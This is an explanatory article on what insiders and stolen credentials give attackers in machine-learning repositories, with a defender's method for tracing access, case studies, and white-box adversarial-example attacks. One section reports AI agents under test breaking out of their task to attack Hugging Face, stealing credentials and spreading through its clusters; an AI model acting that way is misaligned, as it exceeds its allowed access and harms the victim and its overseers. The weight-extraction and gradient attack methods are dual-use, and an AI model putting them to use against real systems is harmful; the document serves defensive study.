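# Insider and stolen-credential access to machine-learning repositories: what an attacker gains from weights, data, logs and settings

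## What training artifacts are and what white-box access means

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples, called weights, rather than from rules that someone wrote. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, determine what the model does with any input. Training also leaves behind datasets, code, settings, logs and earlier copies of the weights. These files and the final weights are all training artifacts. An organisation's machine-learning repository consists of the storage, model registries and experiment trackers where it keeps them.

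Most people who use a model have black-box access, which means they can only send an input and see an output. An insider, meaning a person who misuses authorised access, can open the files in the repository. So can an outsider with a stolen credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a computer system. Programs also have credentials, tied to identities called service accounts, and a thief can use those just as well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

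### From raw data to a deployed model

A hypothetical mail-order shop trains a small language model to draft replies to customers' emails. Its files are typical of such a project.

The work starts with an export of old customer emails and staff replies. Engineers put the export in cloud storage, where the training machines can read it. They then remove duplicates and signatures to produce a second dataset, and hold back part of it for testing. They keep the original export in case they later want to clean it differently, so two copies of the customers' correspondence now exist outside the mail system.

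Another file, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The code for all this is in a code repository, usually with the hyperparameters, which are settings someone chose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the program handles at once). Anyone who wants to repeat the training run, or find out why it failed, needs both the code and the settings.

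During training the program compares the model's predictions with the real next tokens and computes the loss, a single number for the size of the error. It then computes the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η the learning rate. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts these steps using two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. These averages are called the optimizer state. Every few thousand steps, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer state, so that training can resume after a crash. If the shop's model has 100 million weights of four bytes each, the weights fill 400 megabytes and the averages another 800. Twenty checkpoints with both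 take up 24 gigabytes and stay in storage until somebody deletes them.

During training, an experiment tracker collects telemetry, which is data about how a system is running, such as loss curves, gradient statistics and sample outputs. Engineers use it to compare runs. When a version passes its tests, an engineer copies the weights to a model registry under a version number. A service account fetches them, packages them with the serving code and starts the product. The product logs customers' prompts and the drafted replies. Engineers read the log for failures and may use it in the next round of training, which adds new customer text to the repository.

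MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, lists software repositories, container registries, model repositories and object stores as common targets. Its entry *AI Artifacts* adds that many systems may pull files from one registry or data store, so a change there can affect many of them.

Staff need some of these files much more than others. RAND points out that many researchers and engineers have to know a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Most uses of the weights, by contrast, do not require free read access to the whole file. RAND focuses on the weights because they condense everything that went into training. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model once someone has it costs less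 than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND's reasoning concerns the largest models of 2024, and for the shop, the emails may well be worth more than the weights.

Know-how is harder to locate in a particular file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the methods developers use to improve their models. It finds these methods scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and notes that access to the weights can reveal some of these methods.

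### Four degrees of access

What an attacker can work out depends on what he can see. We distinguish four levels of access, each including the one before.

| Degree | What the attacker has | What he knows or can compute exactly | What he must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output text only | The reply to each prompt he sends | Probabilities, and everything inside the model |
| 2 | Output probabilities | The probabilities that the service returns | Gradients, activations, weights, and any probability that the service withholds |
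| 3 | Weights and architecture | The probability of any output, all activations, all gradients | The training data and the course of training |
| 4 | The saved history of training as well | The contents of datasets, earlier weights, settings and logs | Whatever nobody saved, and the result of training runs that nobody made |

The first three levels of access differ greatly in how much work they require of an attacker. Suppose he wants to know the probability the shop's model assigns to a 20-token sentence containing a customer's address. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the sentence has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion. With text alone, the attacker would have to draw on the order of a trillion replies to see it once. With probabilities, he can multiply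 the 20 token probabilities, provided the service lets him score a text of his choosing and reports more than the few most likely tokens. With the weights, he can compute the answer by running the model once on his own machine.

Services differ in how much query access they grant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, sorts this access by how much control users have over the output and how much information they get back. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's output probabilities. Some let users apply a logit bias, a number that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token.

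The third degree of access adds gradients and activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between a model's layers. An outsider who can see output probabilities can approximate a gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and recording how the output changes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,529 queries, one for each of the 150,528 values and one for the unaltered picture. Someone with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The outsider's method is harder to apply to text, because a token can't be changed slightly. Attackers use gradients mainly to work out how to alter inputs so that the model makes errors.

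The weights in the registry may not exactly match the deployed copy, because different hardware rounds differently and engineers often compress weights to fewer bits before deploying them.

At the fourth degree, an attacker who can open the dataset no longer faces some problems, such as membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker with only the model has to infer the answer statistically, but one with the dataset can run a text search. Checkpoints, gradients and logs may reveal more about the data even when the attacker can't open the dataset. This case is common enough to matter, because an organisation can set different permissions for its datasets and its experiment tracker. A credential may therefore give only part of the fourth degree of access, so a defender has to check which parts it opens.

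### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature uses "white-box" for both the third and the fourth degree. Vassilev and colleagues formally define it in the wide sense, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. By that definition, a thief who takes only the shop's weights has gray-box access. In discussing membership inference, however, Vassilev and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters, and they don't mention the data.

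MITRE defines white-box access narrowly. Its entry for Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) describes it as complete knowledge of a model's architecture, parameters and class ontology, which is the list of categories the model can assign. The definition does not include training data, checkpoints or logs. Researchers who study attacks usually use the term the same way.

An administrator often has access to a model's checkpoints and datasets as well as its weights, because these are stored together and permission to manage a storage area normally covers every file in it. When a developer reports that a model withstood white-box attacks, the testers may therefore have had less access than an attacker would get from a stolen administrator account.

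ATLAS has a separate entry for gaining such an account, Valid Accounts (AML.T0012). It covers usernames and passwords as well as the keys that programs use. According to the entry, a compromised credential may lead to further artifacts and may carry permission to alter files in development or production. MITRE rates the maturity of Valid Accounts as "Realized", a stronger grade than the "Demonstrated" it gives Full AI Model Access. An insider can skip this step because the employer has already provided the account.

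### Copying weights and imitating a model

"Stealing a model" can mean two different things. One is copying the file. The other, described in MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, is querying the model many times, collecting the answers and training a separate model to reproduce them. The shop's competitor could do this with only a customer's access, and would end up with a model that writes similar emails but has its own weights.

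*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an imitation's accuracy, meaning whether it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, from its fidelity, meaning whether it gives the same output on every input. A copied file has perfect fidelity, while attackers who imitate a model usually aim for accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction by queries is impossible, and that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive. The second result concerns the hardest cases, though, and researchers have extracted small networks of a simple type with high fidelity. Carlini and colleagues say those methods do not work on production language models because these models are large, have more complicated layers, give outputs of limited precision and take tokens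 as inputs.

Their attack falls between the two acts, since it recovers real weights through queries alone. It exploits the last layer of a language model, which multiplies the hidden state, a list of h numbers computed from the input, by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of W.

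If an attacker collects the scores for n different prompts, where n is greater than the hidden-state size h, the scores can be arranged as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where W is the last layer's weight matrix and H holds the hidden states, so the rank of Q, the number of independent columns, cannot exceed h. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by size, and the rank appears as a sudden drop in those sizes. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the count of significant directions stopped growing at 2,048 however many prompts the researchers added. The same decomposition gives the last layer in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker recovers the layer only up to a change of coordinates that cannot be fully undone.

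Real services returned log probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also accepted a logit bias, so Carlini and colleagues could rebuild the full list of scores by repeating queries with different biases. For less than $20, they extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI helped confirm that the method worked, so the evidence is unusually strong for an attack on a closed system. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

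Even at its best, the attack recovers only the last layer, which in a model of LLaMA 7B's shape holds about 131 million of some 7 billion weights, or 2 per cent. Without the other layers, an attacker cannot compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input. The experiment shows that the second degree of access can reveal part of what the third provides, depending on what the interface returns, but it gives no reason to think that queries can replace a copy of the file.

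### The claim to test

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute a probability or gradient directly, while an outsider has to estimate it from many of the model's answers. An attacker who has the dataset may not need it at all. MITRE describes white-box optimisation as the most effective way to craft an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong or chosen answer. It describes black-box methods as generally weaker, because they need more queries and go through an interface that the victim may be monitoring. An attacker with a copy of the model can work offline, where detection is hard. These are general statements from a catalogue, which gives no measurements to support them.

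Sceptics can reply that queries alone are often enough. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind and note that most membership-inference attacks have been developed for that setting. Attack inputs found on openly published models can also work on closed ones, so an attacker may get white-box access to a model similar to the target without stealing anything. Many products also rely on the same model behind the same interface and so have the same weaknesses, according to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*. If such methods work almost as well as attacks using stolen weights, theft does little more than save the attacker some effort and some risk of discovery. Settling this requires comparing the same attack with and without the weights, using similar resources.

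A deployed product is more than its weights. A shop's product, for example, also has hidden instructions, input and output filters, limits on the number of requests, and perhaps a database of orders from which it fetches details. The weight file contains none of these, so an input that fools the bare model may be stopped by the product's filters. These layers protect the running product against someone who wants to trick it, but they don't stop someone who wants customers' emails from the training data. A thief who wants to use the model himself benefits from the missing filters, and RAND warns that stolen models could be abused this way, without restrictions or monitoring. An administrator's credential may also give access to the filters and the serving configuration along with the weights.

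## Finding out which credentials and people can reach the artifacts

Someone who steals a credential can open every file its owner can open, and often more, because one account's permissions may allow it to take over another account with broader access. A cloud service's permission pages show which files an account can open, but usually not which other accounts it could take over. A defender therefore has to trace access from each identity to each file, including access through other accounts. This is ordinary security practice, and a small company can do it in a spreadsheet.

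### Tracing access in five steps

1. List the artifacts and every copy of each. Copies collect in backups, in the packaged product, on laptops and in test environments that someone set up for a week and forgot. If a copy is encrypted, list its key too. The copy with the weakest protection decides how exposed the file is.
2. List the people and the service accounts. Include contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees whose accounts still work, and AI agents that hold credentials. Include also any link or key that opens files for whoever has it, since no name stands beside it in the staff directory.
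3. Follow the direct permissions. For each identity, write down which copies it may read and which it may change. Count everything inside a folder that it may open, and add the permissions it gets through membership of a group.
4. Follow the indirect permissions. One identity can act as another if it can run code as that identity, read its key, change a program that it will run, or give itself the same role. It can then reach everything the other identity can reach.
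5. Count who can read each artifact and who can change it. The two counts answer different questions, since a reader can take the weights or the data, while a writer can also sabotage them.

Indirect permissions form chains, so one pass through the list is not enough. Let C(i, j) = 1 if identity i can act as identity j, and D(j, f) = 1 if j has direct permission to read file f. Then i can read f if D(i, f) = 1, or if there is a chain

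i → j₁ → j₂ → … → jₖ

in which C = 1 at every arrow and D(jₖ, f) = 1. To find all the chains, start with i alone and add every identity it can act as. Then add every identity that those can act as, and stop when a round adds nobody. With n identities this takes at most n − 1 rounds that add someone. The defender then repeats the work with write permission in place of read permission.

The result includes too many people if the defender overlooked a check, such as a colleague's approval, that blocks a step in the chain. It leaves people out if an arrow is missing because nobody knew that a log contained a key or that a program had a flaw. Missing arrows are the more dangerous error, and most of the cases below involve one.

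### A stolen notebook token at the mail-order shop

The mail-order shop with the email-drafting model has six data scientists, two administrators and four product managers. The data scientists work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write code and run it on the company's machines. All six notebooks use the same service account, called the notebook role. This account can read and change the cleaned emails, change code in the repository, and use the experiment tracker.

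Two other service accounts handle the weights. The build account packages the released weights from the model registry into the product. The trainer account reads the cleaned emails, runs training code that an administrator has approved, and reads and writes checkpoints. The product managers can only view the tracker, where they look at loss curves and sample replies.

The notebook role has no permission on the registry or the checkpoints. A notebook proves that it has this role with a temporary key called a token. If an attacker steals the token and uses it to request the weights from the registry, the registry rejects the request.

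The attacker has two ways around this. The build account runs a script from the code repository whenever the code changes, without requiring approval. The notebook role can change that script, so the attacker can have the build account copy the weights. The attacker can also use the tracker, where some months ago a data scientist investigating a crash recorded all the settings of a training run, including the trainer's storage key. Anyone who can view that run can use the key to open the checkpoints.

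Starting from the notebook role, then, the first round adds the build account and the trainer account. The second round adds nobody. The stolen token is worth the permissions of all three accounts together. Doing the same for everyone at the shop gives these counts:

| Artifact | Can read directly | Can read after tracing | Can change directly | Can change after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights in the registry | 2 people, 1 service account | 8 people, 2 service accounts | 2 people | 2 people |
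| Checkpoints | 2 people, 1 service account | 12 people, 2 service accounts | 2 people, 1 service account | 12 people, 2 service accounts |
| Cleaned emails | 2 people, 2 service accounts | 12 people, 2 service accounts | 2 people, 1 service account | 8 people, 1 service account |

Surprisingly, the list includes the four product managers. A key in one old record would let any of them, or anyone who tricked one of them out of a password, read the customers' emails and take all twenty checkpoints. Replacing that key would remove them from the list.

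The count of two people who can change the released weights covers only the copy in the registry. Someone who controls the build account could put different weights in the package it ships, and someone who alters a checkpoint could wait for an administrator to release it. The defender should therefore also trace where each file goes next when reviewing write access.

Tokens that expire quickly give limited protection because copying the artifacts takes little time. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the shop's weights take 32 seconds to copy and all twenty checkpoints take 32 minutes, so a token that lasts an hour is long enough to copy both.

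### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were after the solutions to the test. It gave its first account on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline's summary.

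The site automatically processes uploaded datasets on machines called workers. The agents' dataset exploited two weaknesses in the program that loads these uploads. One let the agents read files on the worker, including its source code and the secrets and tokens it used. The other let them run their own code on the worker.

They then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud and its clusters (groups of machines managed together to run programs), and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. According to the timeline, they also got into the internal network and the source-control system that holds the company's code.

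Any stranger who could upload a dataset could therefore act as the worker. No permission page would have shown this, because the access depended on software flaws. A defender can still allow for such access by assuming that strangers already control every machine that processes files they upload, then tracing what each machine can reach, starting with the keys stored on it.

One later step relied on existing permissions rather than a software flaw, according to the podcast Dark Perimeter, which draws on Hugging Face's account. A storage driver, a program that attaches disks to other programs, had a role that could start new programs anywhere in the cluster. No rule blocked new programs from having full privileges or access to the host machine's files, and the agents started one with both. Anyone listing the driver's permissions could have found this path beforehand if they had checked what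 a program with those permissions could start as well as which files it could open.

Commentators differ on how much skill the attack took. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it very sophisticated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but the techniques as familiar, and says that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. The point about credentials is more useful for tracing access because, although getting in required finding flaws the company did not know about, much of the spread used existing credentials and permissions.

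Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them, or 44 per cent, on Saturday 11 July, when the agents were moving through the cluster and the network. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days, according to the opening of the timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. So a quarterly review of permissions could have helped only if it had taken place before the attack.

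On 16 July the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It had found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published packages and container images were clean. It was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. By 27 July it had found that they had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test. The only customer records they had read were operational data about search queries on the dataset server.

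These findings come from Hugging Face itself, though it worked with outside forensic specialists. The company reconstructed the events by matching the agents' own logs, retrieved from an outside machine they had used, with records from its own platform. This is better evidence than most victims have, but it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It also shows only what the agents opened, which may be much less than what their credentials could have opened. The agents were apparently looking for one thing, and a thief who wanted private models could have used the same access differently. Defenders drawing on this case should therefore count everything the stolen credentials could reach.

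### Microsoft's storage link

The list of identities has to include links, as an older case shows. In 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a storage link in a public code repository so that others could download open image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

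The link also gave permission to change and delete files. An outsider could therefore have altered the models that other people were downloading.

The link was itself a credential, and Microsoft had published it, so no one had to steal one. It was set to expire in 2051. Wiz pointed out that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, kept no central record of such links, so an administrator could not get a list of them from Azure. Someone following the five steps would have had to search code and documents for these links, or forbid them. Each password in the backups may also open an account somewhere else. Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data.

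### Two engineers: Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Insiders can copy files using the access their jobs give them, without a flaw or a stray key. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In the year from May 2022, he copied more than 500 internal files to his own cloud storage, according to prosecutors cited in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the number above 1,000. In December 2023, shortly before leaving, he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

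The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Published descriptions of the case list no model weights among them. A competitor with money and engineers may gain more from such documents than from one model, because they help it train every later model.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

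The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the recommended range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

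At the trial, the defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury was not persuaded, but the argument matters because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Letting many people read a file makes theft easier and also helps a defendant argue that the owner didn't take those measures.

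The case against Xuechen Li is less settled. Elon Musk's company xAI sued him in August 2025, and its *Complaint* (2025) consists of allegations. Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its model, Grok. xAI says his job gave him access to components across its entire technology stack. It alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base".

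xAI also alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. It says he admitted taking the material, in writing and in person, with his lawyer present. The company had checked its employees' backgrounds, encrypted their devices, trained them in security and made them sign confidentiality agreements. Most of these measures help to choose trustworthy staff or keep strangers out. The agreement gave xAI grounds to sue afterwards, but if the allegations are true, nothing stopped the copying on the day.

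A judge granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Such an order preserves the situation while a case goes on and does not decide whether the claims are true. Li's lawyer had raised the right against self-incrimination because Li might also face criminal charges.

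xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, and the same judge dismissed it on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open what Li himself did.

### Why valid access is harder to detect than a break-in

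An intruder has to try things that ordinary users never do, and many of them fail. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing. Every failure can leave a trace, such as a refused request. Hugging Face discovered the attack when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several of these traces. An employee who opens a file he is allowed to open causes no refusal, and the log entry looks like routine work.

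The arithmetic of alarms makes this worse. Suppose the shop sets an alarm for unusually large downloads. Twelve people working 250 days each make 3,000 person-days a year. One person copies the emails on three of those days, and the alarm catches two of them. It also goes off on 2 per cent of ordinary days, because data scientists do sometimes need the whole dataset. That makes about 60 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

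2 / (2 + 60) ≈ 3 per cent.

Now suppose that an alarm goes off when a program requests full control of its host machine, which almost no ordinary work requires. If the alarm is wrong on only 0.01 per cent of days, the shop gets 0.3 false alarms a year. With the same two real alarms, the chance that any one alarm is real rises to 87 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the difference comes from how often honest people do what triggers the alarm, and they read files very often.

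The number of people who can read a file also matters for detection. Twelve people's ordinary habits produce more false alarms than two people's, and when only two people have access, someone can ask both of them about an alert.

Insiders may also control some of the records of their activity. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors alleged Ding had an intern use his Google badge to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. xAI alleged that Li deleted logs. According to PPC Land, routine security reviews revealed his copying after he had left. A log kept by the storage system, where the user cannot delete it, would survive such an attempt, but someone would still have to read it in time.

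The use of stolen credentials falls somewhere between a break-in and insider misuse, because the thief's requests are valid but he doesn't know the owner's habits and may have to look around. Unusual activity is easier to notice on service accounts than on people's accounts, because service accounts repeat the same few tasks. If the shop's build account has fetched one version of the weights per release for a year and then fetches all of them in one night, there are few, if any, innocent explanations. SANS likewise recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast person.

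### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. The weakest are amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest are the top-priority operations of leading states, with around 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. The third class covers insiders and cybercrime syndicates, and RAND describes it as roughly ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million.

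A resentful engineer has no such budget, but putting him in the same class as a criminal group makes sense because he already has a working account and knows where the files are and perhaps which alarms exist. A criminal group may need months and much of its money to get that far. The comparison is rough because insiders' access varies enormously. An administrator at the shop can open everything directly, while a product manager can open almost nothing unless he finds the stray key. A defender can use the traced counts to tell which of them belongs in the middle class.

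The July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five classes of attacker but lists 44 routes by which they could obtain methods of building models. The experts consulted rated human routes, especially those that exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes, including amateurs. An employee may reveal a method in a casual conversation or a conference talk, which a listener can hear without any technical skill.

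Those ratings came from 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part at other times. They judged each route as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A high rating therefore means that most of the experts thought the route was possible, not that it often succeeds. Nobody tested the routes on a company.

The finding also applies only partly to weights. An engineer can explain a training trick in conversation but can't recite 100 million numbers. To get weights through a person, an attacker has to persuade that person to copy a file or hand over a credential. Tracing access shows whose cooperation would be enough for that, but it can't show who has heard about a method in conversation.

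### The record of stolen weights

Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread too widely to be recalled. In January 2024 a language model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

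In both cases, the developers had given copies to outsiders and somebody passed them on, so nobody had to break into the developer's repository. These copies belong on the list in the first step, even though the developer's own permissions no longer control them. The people to count are everyone at the other organisation who can open the file, and the developer may not know who they are.

RAND counts one or two irreversible leaks, while the *International AI Safety Report* states that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Both can be correct because RAND's count includes leaks by people who received legitimate copies. Such a leak puts the weights permanently out of the developer's control, but it need not count as a theft from the developer.

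The 2026 cases described above include no confirmed theft of weights. Hugging Face reported access to datasets and credentials, and Ding took documents about chips and software. The accusation against Li dates from 2025 and concerns confidential files, reportedly the code base. xAI lists weights among the trade secrets it protects, but that describes its property in general.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may choose not to disclose it. Ding's uploads went on for about a year. xAI reportedly found the alleged copying only after Li had left. Both companies had the means to investigate and a reason to go to court, but a smaller organisation might have neither.

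## Testing how far stolen weights help an attacker craft inputs

Stolen weights help an attacker craft adversarial examples only to the extent that they allow something an outsider can't do with queries alone. The clearest measurements of this advantage come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

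### Why a gradient turns the attack into a calculation

Suppose a classifier labels pictures of 32 by 32 pixels as "cat" or "dog". Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, which makes 3,072 inputs. The classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It labels a picture "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If a picture of a dog scores −0.5, an attacker who wants it labelled "cat" has to raise the score by more than 0.5.

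If he knows the weights, he raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every other input by the same amount. All 3,072 changes then push the score upwards, and the total is

ε × 0.01 × 3,072 = 30.72 ε.

This reaches 0.5 when ε is about 0.016, or roughly 4 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Most people would not notice a change this small.

If he doesn't know the weights, he can toss a coin for each input and move it up or down by 0.016. Most of the pushes now cancel out. The typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

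0.016 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.009,

which is 55 times too small. He would reach 0.5 only if all 3,072 coins came up right. The aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, and the random ones only in proportion to its square root, so the advantage of knowing the weights grows with the picture. At 224 by 224 pixels it is a factor of 388.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why neural networks are so easy to fool. Engineers build networks to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. On a truly linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the aligned change raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Random noise rarely points in the harmful direction. A network trained on pictures with random noise added still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the adversarial examples,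 about as many as a network trained without noise.

In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the weights in this calculation. Someone with the weights computes it once, while an outsider who sees probabilities has to estimate it one input at a time. He gets a more accurate estimate for input i if he nudges it both up and down instead of in one direction only:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

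Here h is a tiny step and eᵢ changes input i alone. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per input, or 6,144 for the whole picture. The linear classifier needs only one round of queries, because its gradient consists of its weights and is the same for every picture. A network's gradient changes with the picture, so a 20-step attack would need 20 estimates, or 122,880 queries.

### Three attacks that use the weights

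The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same work, is the coin-toss example with the right answers filled in:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the model on the picture x, computes the loss for the correct label y, and then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel. He shifts each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and limits the results to between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.25, this raised the error rate of one network on handwritten digits to 89.4 per cent. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

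One large step can overshoot, because the gradient is only accurate near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original picture. At each step it computes the gradient and moves every value by α, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested PGD on a network they had trained to resist such attacks. The network classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten categories, and the attacker could change each value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy was 87.3 per cent without an attack, 56.1 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 per cent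 under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 per cent with 20.

The researchers also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

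Both of these methods fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change δ that makes the model give a chosen answer t. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term measures how far the altered picture is from the original. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's logit for category i, so f measures how far t's logit is below the highest logit among the other categories. f drops to zero or below once t's logit is the highest, and κ sets how large a margin the attacker wants. The attacker writes the altered picture as ½(tanh w + 1), which keeps every value between 0 and 1 without clipping, and adjusts w by gradient descent.

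The attacker still has to find the smallest constant c that works. If c is too small, the model's answer never changes, and if it is too large, the picture changes more than it has to. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which takes 200,000 gradients for one picture. A thief with the weights can compute these on his own computer, while an outsider who estimated each gradient in full would need more than a billion queries for a picture with 3,072 values.

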